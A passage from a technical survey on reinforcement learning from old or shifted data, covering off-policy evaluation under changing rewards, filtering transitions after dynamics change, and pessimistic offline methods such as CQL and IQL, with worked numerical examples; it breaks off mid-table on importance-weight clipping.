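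Often there is no formula for the rewards. For example, nobody can calculate how many steps a tired intern will walk after a message. The designer can instead fit a reward model to recent records and use it to predict the rewards of the old transitions. This takes the dynamics from the old data and the rewards from the recent data. But prediction errors add up over time. By the simulation lemma, a reward error of 0.1 at every step can shift a value by 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 when γ = 0.99.

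Predictions are least reliable for old states that resemble nothing in the recent data. The designer can leave out transitions from these states or lower their predicted rewards, an approach called pessimism. Holding some recent records out of training also helps, because the designer can compare them with the predictions to measure the errors.

### Correcting an old prediction with fresh data

When the goal is to estimate how much reward a policy would earn now, fresh records can both show the size of the error from old data and, on average, remove it from the estimate. In *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023) do this with the difference estimator, a method from survey statistics.

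They begin with one-step decisions, in which the agent sees a situation s, takes an action a and receives a reward. P(s) is the probability of each situation, π is the policy to evaluate and r is the current reward function. Old data supply a prediction r̂ of the reward. The policy's value is

J = Σ P(s) π(a | s) r(s, a) = Σ P(s) π(a | s) r̂(s, a) + Σ P(s) π(a | s) [r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)],

where each sum runs over all situations and actions. This is true for any r̂, because the right-hand side adds the prediction and then subtracts it again. The sum of predictions needs no new rewards. The sum of prediction errors is unknown, but n fresh records from a behaviour policy π_b can estimate it:

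Ĵ = Σ P(s) π(a | s) r̂(s, a) + (1/n) Σᵢ [π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π_b(aᵢ | sᵢ)] · [rᵢ − r̂(sᵢ, aᵢ)].

The ratio is an importance weight. The behaviour policy takes action a with probability π_b(a | s), and multiplying by π/π_b turns this into π(a | s). On average, the correction therefore equals the true sum of errors, so r̂ cancels out. If the prediction is 1,000 too high everywhere, the correction lowers the estimate by 1,000 on average.

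The estimate is unbiased only if r̂ does not depend on the fresh records and the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the new policy would take. If P(s) is unknown, the situations in the fresh data can replace it, as can those in the old data, provided that only the rewards have changed.

A poor prediction makes the estimate noisier. Suppose old data predict 9,000 steps on days with a message, but interns now walk only 7,500. The study sends a message with probability 0.5 each day, and the designer wants to evaluate a policy that always sends one. Days with a message get a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, and the others get 0. The table shows the estimate from four fresh days, by how many of them had a message.

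| Days with a message | No prediction | Old prediction of 9,000 | Accurate prediction of 7,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 3,750 | 8,250 | 7,500 |
| 2 of 4 | 7,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| 3 of 4 | 11,250 | 6,750 | 7,500 |

All three columns average 7,500 in the long run. The outdated prediction is off by 1,500 steps, but using it still cuts the spread to a fifth of what it is without a prediction.

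Liu and colleagues then add a regression step, which uses the fresh records to fit the current reward as β₁ + β₂ · r̂ and replaces r̂ with this adjusted prediction. If every intern now walks 1,500 steps fewer, β₁ can account for the drop. If every effect has halved, β₂ can fall to 0.5. Estimating two numbers takes far fewer records than learning a new reward model.

The fresh records now affect both the prediction and its correction, which introduces a small bias. The bias shrinks as 1/n, while the standard error shrinks only as 1/√n, so with enough records the bias is negligible compared with the standard error. This is what "asymptotically unbiased" means in the paper's title. Liu and colleagues can therefore calculate confidence intervals that are valid for large samples.

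They assume that the rewards stay constant within each interval, such as a day or a week, and that the designer knows when each interval begins. If the designer sets the start of the current interval too early, the fresh data will include outdated records, which biases the correction. If the start dates are unknown, the designer first has to estimate them with a change-point test.

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues divided film ratings from about 2,000 active MovieLens users into 24 intervals of 60 days. Each action was to recommend a genre, and the reward was the user's average rating for that genre during the interval. They also tested data from YouTube with artificial rewards that rose and fell in waves. The accuracy of sliding windows depended heavily on their length, while the accuracy of the difference estimator and its regression version depended little on how much old data the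 prediction used. Predicting from just one earlier interval reduced the error substantially.

The methods differed even more in their confidence intervals. On MovieLens, adding even one old time period to a sliding window made its nominal 95 per cent confidence intervals miss the true value too often. The difference estimator and the regression version both reached the intended coverage, and the regression version had the narrowest intervals of the methods that did.

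For tasks with several steps, the prediction comes from fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates a given policy's Q-values. In a simulated ten-step task with ten fresh episodes per interval, the regression version generally had the lowest error. However, its correction multiplies the importance weights of all the steps, which makes it much noisier in long episodes.

### Forecasting the next change

The methods so far estimate the present value of an action or policy, but a policy may stay in use for months. In the marketing data in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020), one policy's click rate fell from 0.1 to nearly zero by about the middle of the data. During that fall, an average of past click rates would have been far too high an estimate. The paper instead estimates the policy's performance in each past period and extends the trend into the future.

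In the mood-score example, fitting a straight line to 20 weekly averages and taking its latest point gives an error of 0.0019, compared with 0.0034 for the best window. The line has no bias because the drift is linear. If the drift had stopped ten weeks ago, the line would still slope downwards and its error would be 0.0037, compared with 0.0025 for a four-week window. Whether a forecast beats a window depends on whether the past pattern of change continues.

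**Changes that the agent causes.** A trend in old data may also result from the old policy's actions. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that earns 8 a day by walking or 10 by running, but running wears out its motors, which lowers later rewards for both. Suppose each day of running lowers them by 1 per cent. Running still earns 25 per cent more than walking on any given day, but over 100 days a robot that always runs earns about 634, compared with 800 for one that always walks.

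If the stored data come mostly from running, the estimated reward for walking also declines. Extending that decline would make walking look bad, even though it causes no wear. Chandak and colleagues' method, OPEN, therefore uses importance weights twice:

1. It estimates what the new policy would have earned in each past episode.
2. It weights each pair of successive episodes by how likely the new policy was to have acted as the old one did in the earlier episode. This estimates how performance changes when the new policy causes the wear.
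3. It fits a regression that predicts the next episode's performance from the current one, then applies it repeatedly to forecast future episodes.

The regression's input is a noisy estimate, and this noise flattens the fitted relationship. If the noise is as large as the signal, an ordinary regression gives only half the true slope. OPEN therefore first predicts each episode's performance from the previous episode's estimate and uses this smoother prediction as the input. This works because the previous estimate is related to the current performance but uncorrelated with the noise in the current estimate. Statisticians call such a variable an instrument.

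OPEN assumes that performance changes in a fixed way, and that past performance is enough to predict the next change. Wear at a steady rate fits these assumptions well, but a motor that runs normally for a year and then breaks does not, unless its past performance showed signs of the coming failure.

Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN on this robot and on a car with a weakening engine, a diabetes simulator and a simulation of air ambulances, with 30 trials for each setting. A method that ignored change did well when nothing changed, but its bias grew as change got faster. OPEN often predicted future performance better than this method and Prognosticator, an earlier method that fits a curve to past performance. When change was fast, OPEN's estimates sometimes varied so much that its total error was high despite its low bias.

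**Changes that repeat.** In *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) look for past records with the same time feature as the future date, such as the weekday or season, instead of extending a trend. To predict next Saturday, their method, OPFV, uses a version of the difference estimator that computes the correction only from Saturday records. If Saturdays make up a seventh of the data, each Saturday record gets an extra weight of 7. A reward model trained on all the data accounts for differences between one Saturday and the next.

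OPFV assumes that records with the same time feature differ only in ways the reward model can predict. A finer feature, such as "Saturday in August", makes this more plausible but leaves fewer matching records, so the choice is again a trade-off between bias and variance. OPFV estimates both for each candidate feature and uses the estimates to choose one. It estimates bias by measuring how far each candidate's result is from the result with the finest feature.

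Shimizu and colleagues also used OPFV to train policies on about a month of data from KuaiRec, a video app dataset. They evaluated the policies on the following month, with the share of each video that users watched as the reward. Policies trained with OPFV scored 1.67 on average, compared with 1.48 for a method that predicts rewards and 1.39 for Prognosticator. With the weekday as the time feature and no tuning, OPFV scored 1.60. But the scores varied widely over the ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.63 for OPFV, so its lead of 0.19 over reward prediction is less than one standard error. The scores are also estimates from logged data, since the researchers did not deploy the policies. In their simulations, OPFV did about as well as other methods when the time feature explained little of the reward.

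**Changes in what the agent observes.** If a robot's position sensor is recalibrated every day, its readings may be off by a different amount each time. The dynamics and rewards stay the same, so the old transitions are still correct, but the robot misjudges its position and chooses an action suited to somewhere else. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) presents FORL, a method that corrects the observations without changing the trained policy.

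FORL uses a general-purpose forecasting model to predict the sensor's offset from earlier offsets, and a second model, trained on the old transitions, to infer possible positions from the robot's recent movements. An offset that stays constant during an episode doesn't affect the measured movements, because it cancels out when one observation is subtracted from the next. For example, a robot that moves three steps north and then hits a wall must have started three steps south of some wall. Several places in a maze may fit this description. For each coordinate, FORL picks the forecast that comes closest to one of the possible positions.

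Ada and colleagues took offsets from five real-world time series and added them to the observations in simulated tasks. The table gives average scores over the five series.

| Task | No correction | Forecast alone | FORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 10.0 | 37.2 | 74.1 |
| Large maze | 3.5 | 7.1 | 38.8 |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 6.0 | 12.0 | 34.6 |
| Kitchen tasks with a robot arm | 13.8 | 18.1 | 21.3 |
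| Moving a cube with a robot arm | 0.1 | 5.2 | 45.7 |

The main tests assume that each offset is a constant added to the observation throughout an episode, and that the true past offsets become available from time to time. If past offsets are never available, the robot can still correct its observations using its movements alone, which improved on no correction by about 151 per cent. A forecast that is not checked against the movements can make performance worse. On one of the five series, it lowered the score in the large maze from 16.2 to 2.4, while FORL, which includes the check, raised it to 42.9.

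## Filtering and correcting data from changed dynamics

A change in dynamics makes the next states in stored transitions wrong, whereas a faulty sensor leaves the transitions correct. A designer usually can't recompute next states the way they can recompute rewards, because no record shows where the same action would lead today.

Researchers usually study this problem with about a million old transitions and 10 to 200 times fewer from the current environment, called the target domain. Both environments have the same states, actions and reward function, and each transition is labeled with the environment it came from. Simply pooling the data lets the old transitions dominate training, so the designer needs a way to tell which of them still match the current dynamics.

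### Estimating the change with two classifiers

One way to check whether an old transition still holds is to divide the probability of its next state under the current dynamics, T_now, by its probability under the old dynamics, T_old. Estimating the two probabilities separately requires a model of each environment, which is hard to learn for a robot whose state contains a hundred numbers. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) introduced DARC, which uses two classifiers to estimate the ratio directly.

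Both classifiers predict whether a transition is old or current. The first uses the state, action and next state, and the second uses only the state and action. The odds that a transition is current are the probability that it is current divided by the probability that it is old. By Bayes' rule,

odds(current | s, a, s′) = [T_now(s′ | s, a) / T_old(s′ | s, a)] · odds(current | s, a).

The odds on the right depend on how often each dataset contains that state and action. Adding the next state multiplies them by the ratio of the dynamics. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

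log [T_now(s′ | s, a) / T_old(s′ | s, a)] = log-odds(current | s, a, s′) − log-odds(current | s, a).

Suppose the first classifier gives a transition a 0.2 probability of being current and the second gives it 0.5. The log ratio is ln(0.2/0.8) − ln(0.5/0.5) = −1.39 − 0 = −1.39. Since e^−1.39 is 0.25, the recorded next state is a quarter as likely now as it was before.

The second classifier cancels out changes in the behaviour policy. When the intern study cut its messages from half of all days to a tenth, a single classifier could tell old records from new ones by the message alone. If the interns still respond as before, the next state doesn't help to distinguish old records from new ones. With 500 old and 100 new message records, both DARC classifiers would then give each of these records a 1/6 probability of being new, so the log ratio is 0 and the old records count as valid.

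### From a log ratio to a reward penalty

For the delivery robot's damaged shortcut, the ratio is 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 for a success and 0.6/0.1 = 6 for a failure. Using these ratios as importance weights would correct the old data exactly. The 810 old successes would count as 360 and the 90 old failures as 540, which would give the shortcut its true value of 4. But these weights can become extremely large or small, and Eysenbach and colleagues report that weighting did poorly in their experiments. They add the logarithm of the ratio to the reward instead.

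The derivation starts from an ideal distribution over trajectories in the current environment, where a trajectory's probability is proportional to its probability under the current dynamics times the exponential of its total reward. It then seeks the policy whose trajectories in the old environment come closest to this ideal, as measured by the KL divergence, the average log ratio between two distributions. If the dynamics were the same, they would cancel out of the ratio, and the best policy would maximise reward plus a bonus for varied actions. Because the current dynamics T_now differ from the old dynamics T_old, each step adds a term log(T_now / T_old), which works like an extra reward. For example, if a wall now blocks the middle of a room, an agent that practises in the old room receives a large penalty for walking through the middle and learns to go around.

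This adjustment steers the agent away from changed transitions without correcting their values. At the shortcut, it lowers the reward for an old success from 10 to 9.19 and raises the reward for an old failure from 0 to 1.79. The average over the old attempts falls only from 9 to 8.45, so the robot still prefers the shortcut to the road, which is worth 7. The designer would have to multiply the adjustment by at least 3.6 to make the robot switch, and the right multiplier depends on the scale of the rewards.

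The adjustment also lowers the estimated value of an action that has improved, because the log ratio averaged over the old dynamics is the negative of a KL divergence and can never be positive. If the shortcut's success rate had risen from 40 to 90 per cent, the average adjustment over the old attempts would be −0.75. The robot would value the shortcut at 3.25, although it is now worth 9.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that their policy is close to optimal if every transition that is possible now was also possible before, and if the best current policy earns about as much in the old environment as in the current one. The improved shortcut breaks the second condition, so the proof doesn't cover it.

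DARC practises in the old environment, usually a simulator, and collects a little data from the current one as it goes. *DARA* applies the same idea to stored data. It trains the two classifiers on the old and current datasets, then replaces each old reward r with

r − η · log [T_old(s′ | s, a) / T_now(s′ | s, a)],

where η is the multiplier. A standard offline algorithm then trains on both datasets. In its own experiments, some of them on a real four-legged robot, *DARA* reported higher scores than standard offline methods.

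Later tests found no such advantage. In *MOBODY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the DARA penalty on 32 simulated tasks and got a total score of 890.6, compared with 901.5 for plain pooling. The penalty also scored lower than pooling on Liu and Long's 12 walking and running tasks (297.9 versus 326.6) and on 20 tasks from Qiao and colleagues (947.5 versus 950.3).

Guo and colleagues suggest that the log ratio becomes ill-defined when the next states under the old and current dynamics barely overlap, which is common in simulators with little or no randomness. If an action used to move a leg by exactly 10 centimetres and now moves it by exactly 9, the old next state is now impossible and the log ratio is minus infinity. The same would be true if the action now moved the leg by 2 centimetres. A trained classifier returns a finite number in both cases, but that number is a poor measure of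 the size of the change.

DARC and DARA now serve mostly as baselines, replaced by methods that select old transitions, compare their values or model the current dynamics. Guo and colleagues still apply the DARA penalty to the old transitions that their method reuses.

### What the newer filters measure

IGDF (Wen et al., 2024) scores each old transition by how well its next state fits the current dynamics. To learn the score, a network takes a state and action from the current data and tries to identify the true next state, which is mixed with next states from the old data. If it scores the true next state 8 and three wrong ones 1, 1 and 2, it assigns the true one a probability of 8/12. The trained score reflects mutual information, which is how much a state and action reveal about the next state. IGDF then keeps only the highest-scoring old transitions in each batch for training. However,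 many of the wrong options come from unrelated situations, so the network may do well at this task without learning the small differences caused by the change in dynamics.

OTDF, by Lyu and colleagues (2025), uses optimal transport, the calculation behind the Wasserstein distance. It treats each transition as a point made up of its state, action and next state, finds how to move the old points onto the current ones with the least total movement, and keeps the old transitions that move the shortest distance. In *Composite Flow Matching for Reinforcement Learning with Shifted-Dynamics Data*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that this compares whole transitions rather than the next states that follow from the same state and action. If the current data contain no stairs, an old record of climbing stairs will be far from the current data even though the dynamics of stairs haven't changed.

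A change may also affect only some situations, such as icy ground. Xia and colleagues therefore estimate the change separately in each region:

1. Group the current transitions into 30 or 50 clusters by next state.
2. Assign each old transition to the cluster with the closest next state, and drop those that are far from every cluster.
3. In each cluster, train a classifier to tell old transitions from current ones by their states and actions.
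4. Convert its predictions into an estimate of the KL divergence between the old and current dynamics in that cluster.
5. Keep 90 per cent of the old transitions in clusters with a low divergence, 80 per cent in the middle group and 70 per cent in clusters with a high one.

Step 4 works only if both datasets contain a similar mix of states and actions. In the intern study, the classifier could again separate old from new days by the messages alone, and the method would report a change in dynamics where there was none. DARC prevents this error with a second classifier, which this method lacks. The problem is probably small in Xia and colleagues' main tests, where similarly trained policies of medium skill collected both datasets.

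The filter is mild, and versions that discarded more data did worse. Xia and colleagues also give less weight to doubtful transitions during training and penalise policies that stray from the actions in the current data. Without this penalty, their method did poorly on Hopper, the one-legged robot, under changed gravity. Adding the penalty to other methods did not make them perform as well, so it explains only part of the improvement.

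A transition can match the current dynamics and still show a useless action. Qiao and colleagues therefore combine IGDF's score with an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. They learn the advantage from the old data, rescale it to lie between 0 and 1, and rank old transitions by

0.7 · (IGDF score) + 0.3 · (rescaled advantage).

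The top half of each batch goes into training. On 20 tasks with altered joints, this raised IGDF's total from 1,001.6 to 1,164.7, and a similar addition raised OTDF's from 986.5 to 1,172.3. Plain pooling scored 950.3. IGDF improved on all eight tasks whose data included expert behaviour. The current data consisted of a tenth of a standard dataset, often around 100,000 transitions, so these totals are not comparable with results from studies that used 5,000.

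Old expert actions worked well in these tests, which seems to conflict with Liu and Long's finding that a policy does badly when it imitates old actions. Which robot was restricted may explain part of the difference. In Qiao and colleagues' tests, the old robot had restricted joints and the current one could move freely, so it could make any movement that the old expert made. Liu and Long restricted the current robot, cutting one of HalfCheetah's thigh joints to 1 per cent of its original range, so an old way of running that relied on that joint no longer works.

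### When a wrong next state does no harm

An old transition can also be useful when its next state is wrong. Suppose the road used to take the delivery robot to a customer's front gate, but a new one-way system takes it to the back gate. The old next state is now impossible, so a filter based on the ratio of dynamics would discard the record. But if finishing the delivery is worth 8 from either gate, the discounted value of the next state is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 in both cases, so the record still gives the right Bellman target.

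Liu and Long's method compares these targets directly. For each old transition, it calculates

mismatch = | (r + γ · V(s′)) − (r̂ + γ · V(ŝ′)) |,

where r and s′ are the stored reward and next state, and r̂ and ŝ′ are a model's predictions for the same state and action in the current environment. V is a value function trained only on current data. The method weights each old transition in proportion to e^(−mismatch). For the one-way system, the mismatch is 0 and the record keeps full weight. If the back gate were often locked, so that finishing from there was worth only 4, the mismatch would be 3.6 and the record would get about 3 per cent of that weight.

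An earlier method, VGDF, also compares the values of old and current next states, but it needs an agent that can still act in the current environment, while Liu and Long's method needs only stored data. Liu and Long replayed old actions in the altered simulator to measure the true errors in the targets. These errors rose with the estimated mismatch on both tasks they examined.

The estimate depends on a model and a value function that have seen only a few thousand current transitions. Liu and Long first train the model on both datasets, so that it learns general features of the robot's movement, and then refine it on current data alone. They prove that the true error is at most

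mismatch + (1 + γL) · ε,

where ε is the model's prediction error and L is the steepest rate at which V changes between nearby states. For a walking robot, V can fall sharply between a posture that is barely stable and one that leads to a fall. In such places L is large and the guarantee is weak, although these are often the places where a correct value matters most.

### Learning the current dynamics

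After a large change in dynamics, few old transitions may be worth keeping as they are. The designer can instead train a model of the current dynamics and use it to generate new transitions. But 5,000 current transitions are too few to train this model, and adding the old data makes it learn mostly the old dynamics.

Guo and colleagues' method, MOBODY, separates what the two environments share from what differs. On a surface with more friction, a robot has to push harder to reach the same position, but the position itself means the same thing as before. MOBODY therefore uses one network to encode states and another to turn the result into a next state, and trains both on all the data. Only the network that encodes actions has separate versions for the old and current environments. The prediction is

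s′ = F(z + A(z, a)),

where z is the encoded state, F is the shared network, and A is the old or current action encoder. The million old transitions teach F how the robot's body moves, and the 5,000 current ones mainly have to teach A what each action now does.

The agent then practises in this model, with a lower reward wherever the model's prediction of the next state is uncertain. It learns Q-values from the practice data, the current data, and the old data with the DARA penalty applied. Its policy also imitates stored actions, giving more weight to those with high estimated Q-values.

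MOBODY's model predicted only moderately better than simpler models. Over four tasks with gravity or friction halved, its average squared error was 1.63, compared with 1.84 for a single model trained on both datasets and 2.23 for one trained only on current data. Guo and colleagues did not report this comparison for larger changes, where MOBODY gains most over other methods. Weighting the imitation seems to matter as much as the model does. On eight tasks with Walker2d, a two-legged walker, MOBODY's total score was 406. It fell to 272 with a model trained only on current data, and to 263 with MOBODY's own model but unweighted imitation.

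Other methods produce data that fit the current environment. DmC uses a diffusion model to create transitions similar to the current ones. *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (2026) alters selected old transitions to match the current dynamics. Won and colleagues use the old data to learn how high-reward transitions differ from low-reward ones, rather than transferring the transitions themselves. They reason that this relationship may be easier to estimate from plentiful old data than from scarce current data.

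### How much the methods improve scores

Guo et al. and Xia et al. tested their methods on the same 32 tasks, in which four simulated robots faced gravity or friction at 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times the original strength. The methods learned from a million old transitions and 5,000 current ones from policies of medium skill. The table averages their published scores over the 16 smaller changes and the 16 larger ones, on the usual scale from 0 (random) to 100 (expert).

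| Method | Halved or doubled | A tenth or five times |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pooling | 36.5 | 19.9 |
| DARA penalty | 36.2 | 19.4 |
| IGDF | 36.9 | 20.4 |
| OTDF | 38.3 | 24.6 |
| DmC | 40.7 | 24.7 |
| Local filter (Xia and colleagues) | 44.1 | 31.4 |
| Learned dynamics (Guo and colleagues) | 46.9 | 42.3 |

The first two rows and the last come from Guo and colleagues, and the others from Xia and colleagues. More than a dozen scores for pooling and DARA appear in opposite columns in the two papers, so the labels are probably swapped in one of them. The totals for pooling and DARA are too close for this to affect the comparison, but some individual scores are uncertain. On Walker2d with doubled friction, for example, pooling scored either 72.9 or 65.4, both above the local filter's 62.0.

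IGDF barely improves on pooling. Learning the current dynamics beats the local filter only slightly after smaller changes but by a large margin after bigger ones, which fits the idea that filters run out of usable transitions. But neither study tested the other's method, and some of the scores vary widely. On Walker2d with gravity five times as strong, MOBODY averaged 46.1 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 20.7.

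Liu and Long used the same amounts of data and ran four of the same tasks, those with friction five times as high.

| Robot | Plain pooling | Xia and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Liu and Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 45.0 | 54.7 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| Ant | 7.8 | 28.6 | 31.2 | 62.9 |
| Walker2d | 5.4 | 15.9 | 27.4 | 40.8 |
| Hopper | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8.1 | 8.2 |

Liu and Long's method totalled 584.2 over all 12 of their walking and running tasks, which also include altered bodies and joints, compared with 451.2 for MOBODY and 326.6 for plain pooling. On eight tasks with a simulated hand, the totals were 453.4, 333.2 and 300.7, respectively. Matching Bellman targets therefore has the best results so far with 5,000 current transitions, but Liu and Long, who invented the method, ran these tests themselves.

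No method worked on Hopper with five times the friction. A method that does well on one robot can also fail on another. SRPO, which assumes that good policies visit similar states before and after the change, scored 109.2 on HalfCheetah with halved friction, compared with 69.5 for MOBODY. On Walker2d, also with halved friction, SRPO scored −0.2, slightly worse than random actions.

### Collecting new data where the gap is largest

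An agent that can still act in the current environment can also use the estimated gap to decide what to try next. Kong and colleagues estimate the gap with flow matching, which trains a network to move samples gradually from one distribution to another. Their first flow turns random noise into next states that follow the old dynamics, and a second flow adjusts those states to follow the current dynamics.

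The average distance that the second flow moves its samples estimates the Wasserstein distance between the old and current next states. In the example of the leg that used to move 10 centimetres, this distance is 1 centimetre if the leg now moves 9 and 8 centimetres if it now moves 2, while the KL divergence is infinite in both cases. Because the second flow starts from the old model, it has to learn only what changed. Kong and colleagues prove that this tightens the guarantee on prediction error whenever the old model's next states are closer to the current ones than random noise is.

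The agent trains on its new data and on the old transitions with the smallest gaps. It also receives a bonus for actions with a large estimated gap, because its reliable data cover those actions least. In all five tasks where Kong and colleagues varied the bonus, removing it gave the lowest or second-lowest return. A similar bonus could help the delivery robot that never retries its repaired shortcut, but it might not, because without new attempts the robot can only estimate the gap there by extrapolating from other places.

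Kong and colleagues tested their method on 27 tasks with altered bodies, joints or friction. They allowed 40,000 steps in the current environment, eight times the 5,000 transitions in the offline studies. Their method had an average return of 2,193, compared with 878 for an agent that used no old data and 1,920 for one that used all the old data, with some imitation of its actions. Three earlier methods that estimate the gap or compare values each averaged between 1,783 and 1,868, less than the agent that used all the old data.

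These are raw returns, and HalfCheetah's are much higher than the other robots'. HalfCheetah accounts for about 85 per cent of the improvement from 1,920 to 2,193. On one Walker2d task with restricted joints, using all the old data gave a return of 2,973, almost twice the 1,568 from Kong and colleagues' method.

Another experiment applied the method to planning ranger patrols against poaching, in a simulation based on two national parks in Uganda. The agent had old data from Murchison Falls and had to learn patrols for Queen Elizabeth National Park. It earned 8.8 per cent more reward than the best alternative and 20.8 per cent more than an agent that learned from scratch.

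### Using these methods outside a simulator

Apart from *DARA*'s four-legged robot, all these results come from simulations. The simulated changes are also simpler than most real ones. Gravity or friction changes once, by a fixed factor, and the rewards stay the same. Real wear is gradual, and data collected over several years may come from several earlier environments. *Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more realistic test, in which the old data come in equal parts from four altered versions of the robot and from policies of varying skill, but the old records are still labelled as old. Anyone working with an unlabelled log first has to work out when the change happened, and a wrong date would put outdated transitions in the small dataset that all these methods treat as correct.

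That dataset may also be too small to measure the change. Suppose the delivery robot has made only five attempts at the damaged shortcut. If the true success rate is 40 per cent, there is still an 8 per cent chance that all five fail. A simple count would then put the success rate at zero, and a filter would discard all 810 old successes. Xia and colleagues have 5,000 current transitions and 50 clusters, or about 100 transitions per cluster. Their method stayed fairly stable when they removed up to half of the current data, but did noticeably worse with only 500 to 1,000 transitions left. It also did worse when a less skilled policy had collected the current data, so a few thousand transitions from random actions are less useful than the same number from a competent policy.

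Choosing the settings may be the hardest part to reproduce. Xia and colleagues selected the number of clusters and the strength of their policy penalty from short lists, and the best strength varied with the size of the change in dynamics. In Kong and colleagues' tests, keeping 70 per cent of the old transitions helped on HalfCheetah and often hurt on Walker2d. Qiao and colleagues used the same settings for every task, which is easier to copy, but they first compared several values on four tasks. All three groups judged their settings by running the trained policies in a simulator of the current environment. A hospital or factory with only stored data can't test policies this way safely. It could set aside some of its current records to estimate how well each policy would do, but this leaves fewer for training, and the estimates may be too noisy to separate policies whose true scores differ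 by only a few points.

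## Learning from actions chosen by older policies

Stored data can mislead an agent even when every record is accurate and the environment hasn't changed. If an older policy chose the actions, the data contains many examples of the actions that policy usually took and few or none of the others, so the agent has to guess what those other actions would do.

Learning from actions chosen by older policies is harder when the agent can no longer add experience of its own. Levine and colleagues point out that many methods that can learn from a replay buffer often fail on a fixed dataset. Much of the trouble comes from how Q-learning estimates the value of actions that aren't in the dataset.

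### Why untried actions look too good

Suppose the delivery robot's log covers trips at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, with average rewards of 2, 4 and 6. A straight line fits these averages perfectly and assigns a value of 20 to driving at 10 metres per second, but the robot would crash at that speed and earn nothing. The Bellman backup takes the maximum over all actions, so it uses the value of 20. With γ = 0.9 and no other rewards on the way, the preceding state gets a value of 18, and the state before that gets 16.2.

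Overestimation also occurs when the errors are random and average zero. Suppose ten untried actions are each worth 5, and the learned estimates miss by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of the ten estimates is then about 6.54 on average, because the maximum favours whichever action has the luckiest error. Each new round of training uses these inflated estimates as targets, a practice called bootstrapping (unrelated to the statistical bootstrap in change-point tests). If every state is like this one and each round brings new errors, the overestimate b settles where

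b = 0.9 · (b + 1.54),

which is about 13.9. The agent would value actions worth 5 at nearly 19.

An agent that can still act would try driving at 10 metres per second, crash, and record a reward of 0. An offline agent never makes that trip, so its estimate stays at 20 however long it trains.

### Three remedies

The usual remedies are all forms of pessimism. The most direct one keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. In a simple version by Fujimoto and Gu from 2021, the policy π maximises the average over all records of

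λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

where a is the recorded action and λ sets how much value counts against imitation. If the robot's log contains all three speeds equally often, λ = 1 gives a speed of 3 metres per second, the best one in the log. With λ = 8, the robot is back at 10. The penalty also ties the robot to bad habits in the data. If nearly all the trips were at 1 metre per second, λ = 1 would hold it at about 2, even though the log shows that 3 is better.

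Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, lowers the values of uncovered actions. It minimises

α · average of [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action) ] + ½ · average of (Q − target)².

The logarithm of the summed exponentials is close to the largest Q-value in the state. If the Q-values are 6 for the recorded speed and 20 for the untried one, the logarithm is about 20 and the bracket is about 14. A flexible network can shrink the bracket by lowering the 20, because no recorded outcome conflicts with a lower value. Moving the 6 away from its target would raise the squared error, so it stays roughly the same. A large α protects the agent better against overestimation but also makes it underrate good actions that are rare in the data.

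Implicit Q-learning (IQL), by Kostrikov, Nair and Levine in 2021, never evaluates an unrecorded action during training. It fits a state value V(s) to the Q-values of the recorded actions by minimising

|τ − 1[Q < V]| · (Q − V)²,

where 1[Q < V] is 1 if Q is below V and 0 otherwise. With τ above 0.5, an action that is better than V counts for more than one that is worse. If a state's records show two equally common actions worth 4 and 8, τ = 0.5 gives their average of 6, τ = 0.9 gives 7.6, and values of τ closer to 1 approach 8 without ever exceeding it. The Bellman target is then r + γ · V(s′), so the maximum over all actions disappears.

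Kostrikov and colleagues found little difference between the three methods on nine standard datasets from simulated walking and running robots. Fujimoto and Gu's method averaged about 75, conservative Q-learning 78 and IQL 77. The differences were larger on six mazes, where the agent has to join parts of different recorded routes. The averages there were about 27, 51 and 63, in the same order.

Researchers still use these ideas. IQL is the usual baseline in the 2025 and 2026 studies of changed dynamics described earlier, and several methods that beat it, including those of Xia and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues, also keep the policy near stored actions. But pessimism about untried actions does not protect against false transitions. The store holds 900 pre-flood attempts at the shortcut. With that much coverage, a pessimistic robot would accept the shortcut's inflated value and might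 avoid a better route that has only a few records.

### Importance weights and clipping

Many learners use a policy gradient instead of a maximum over Q-values. They raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lower it for those that turned out worse. The size of the change depends on the action's advantage over the policy's average. This works if the data reflect how the current policy would act. When an older policy chose the actions, importance weights can correct the mix of actions, much as they did when estimating a policy's value under changing rewards.

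A single decision is weighted by one ratio, but an episode is weighted by the product of the ratios at every step. If the current policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each of 50 recorded actions, the episode's weight is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. If it is 0.9 times as likely each time, the weight is about 0.005. Two policies that differ only slightly at each step can assign very different probabilities to a whole episode.

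Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure the damage with the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

If one of ten episodes has a weight of 117 and the other nine have weights of 1, the effective sample size is 1.2, compared with ten if the weights were equal. An average over these episodes is about as noisy as an average over one or two episodes.

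Clipping caps the weights. With a cap of 8, the same ten episodes count as 4.0. But clipping also introduces bias. Suppose there is a single decision, and the old policy took action A 1 per cent of the time while the new one takes it half the time, so A has a weight of 50. If A earns 10 and the alternative earns 0, the new policy is worth 5.

| | Average estimate | Typical error, 100 records | Typical error, 10,000 records |
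|---|---|---|---|
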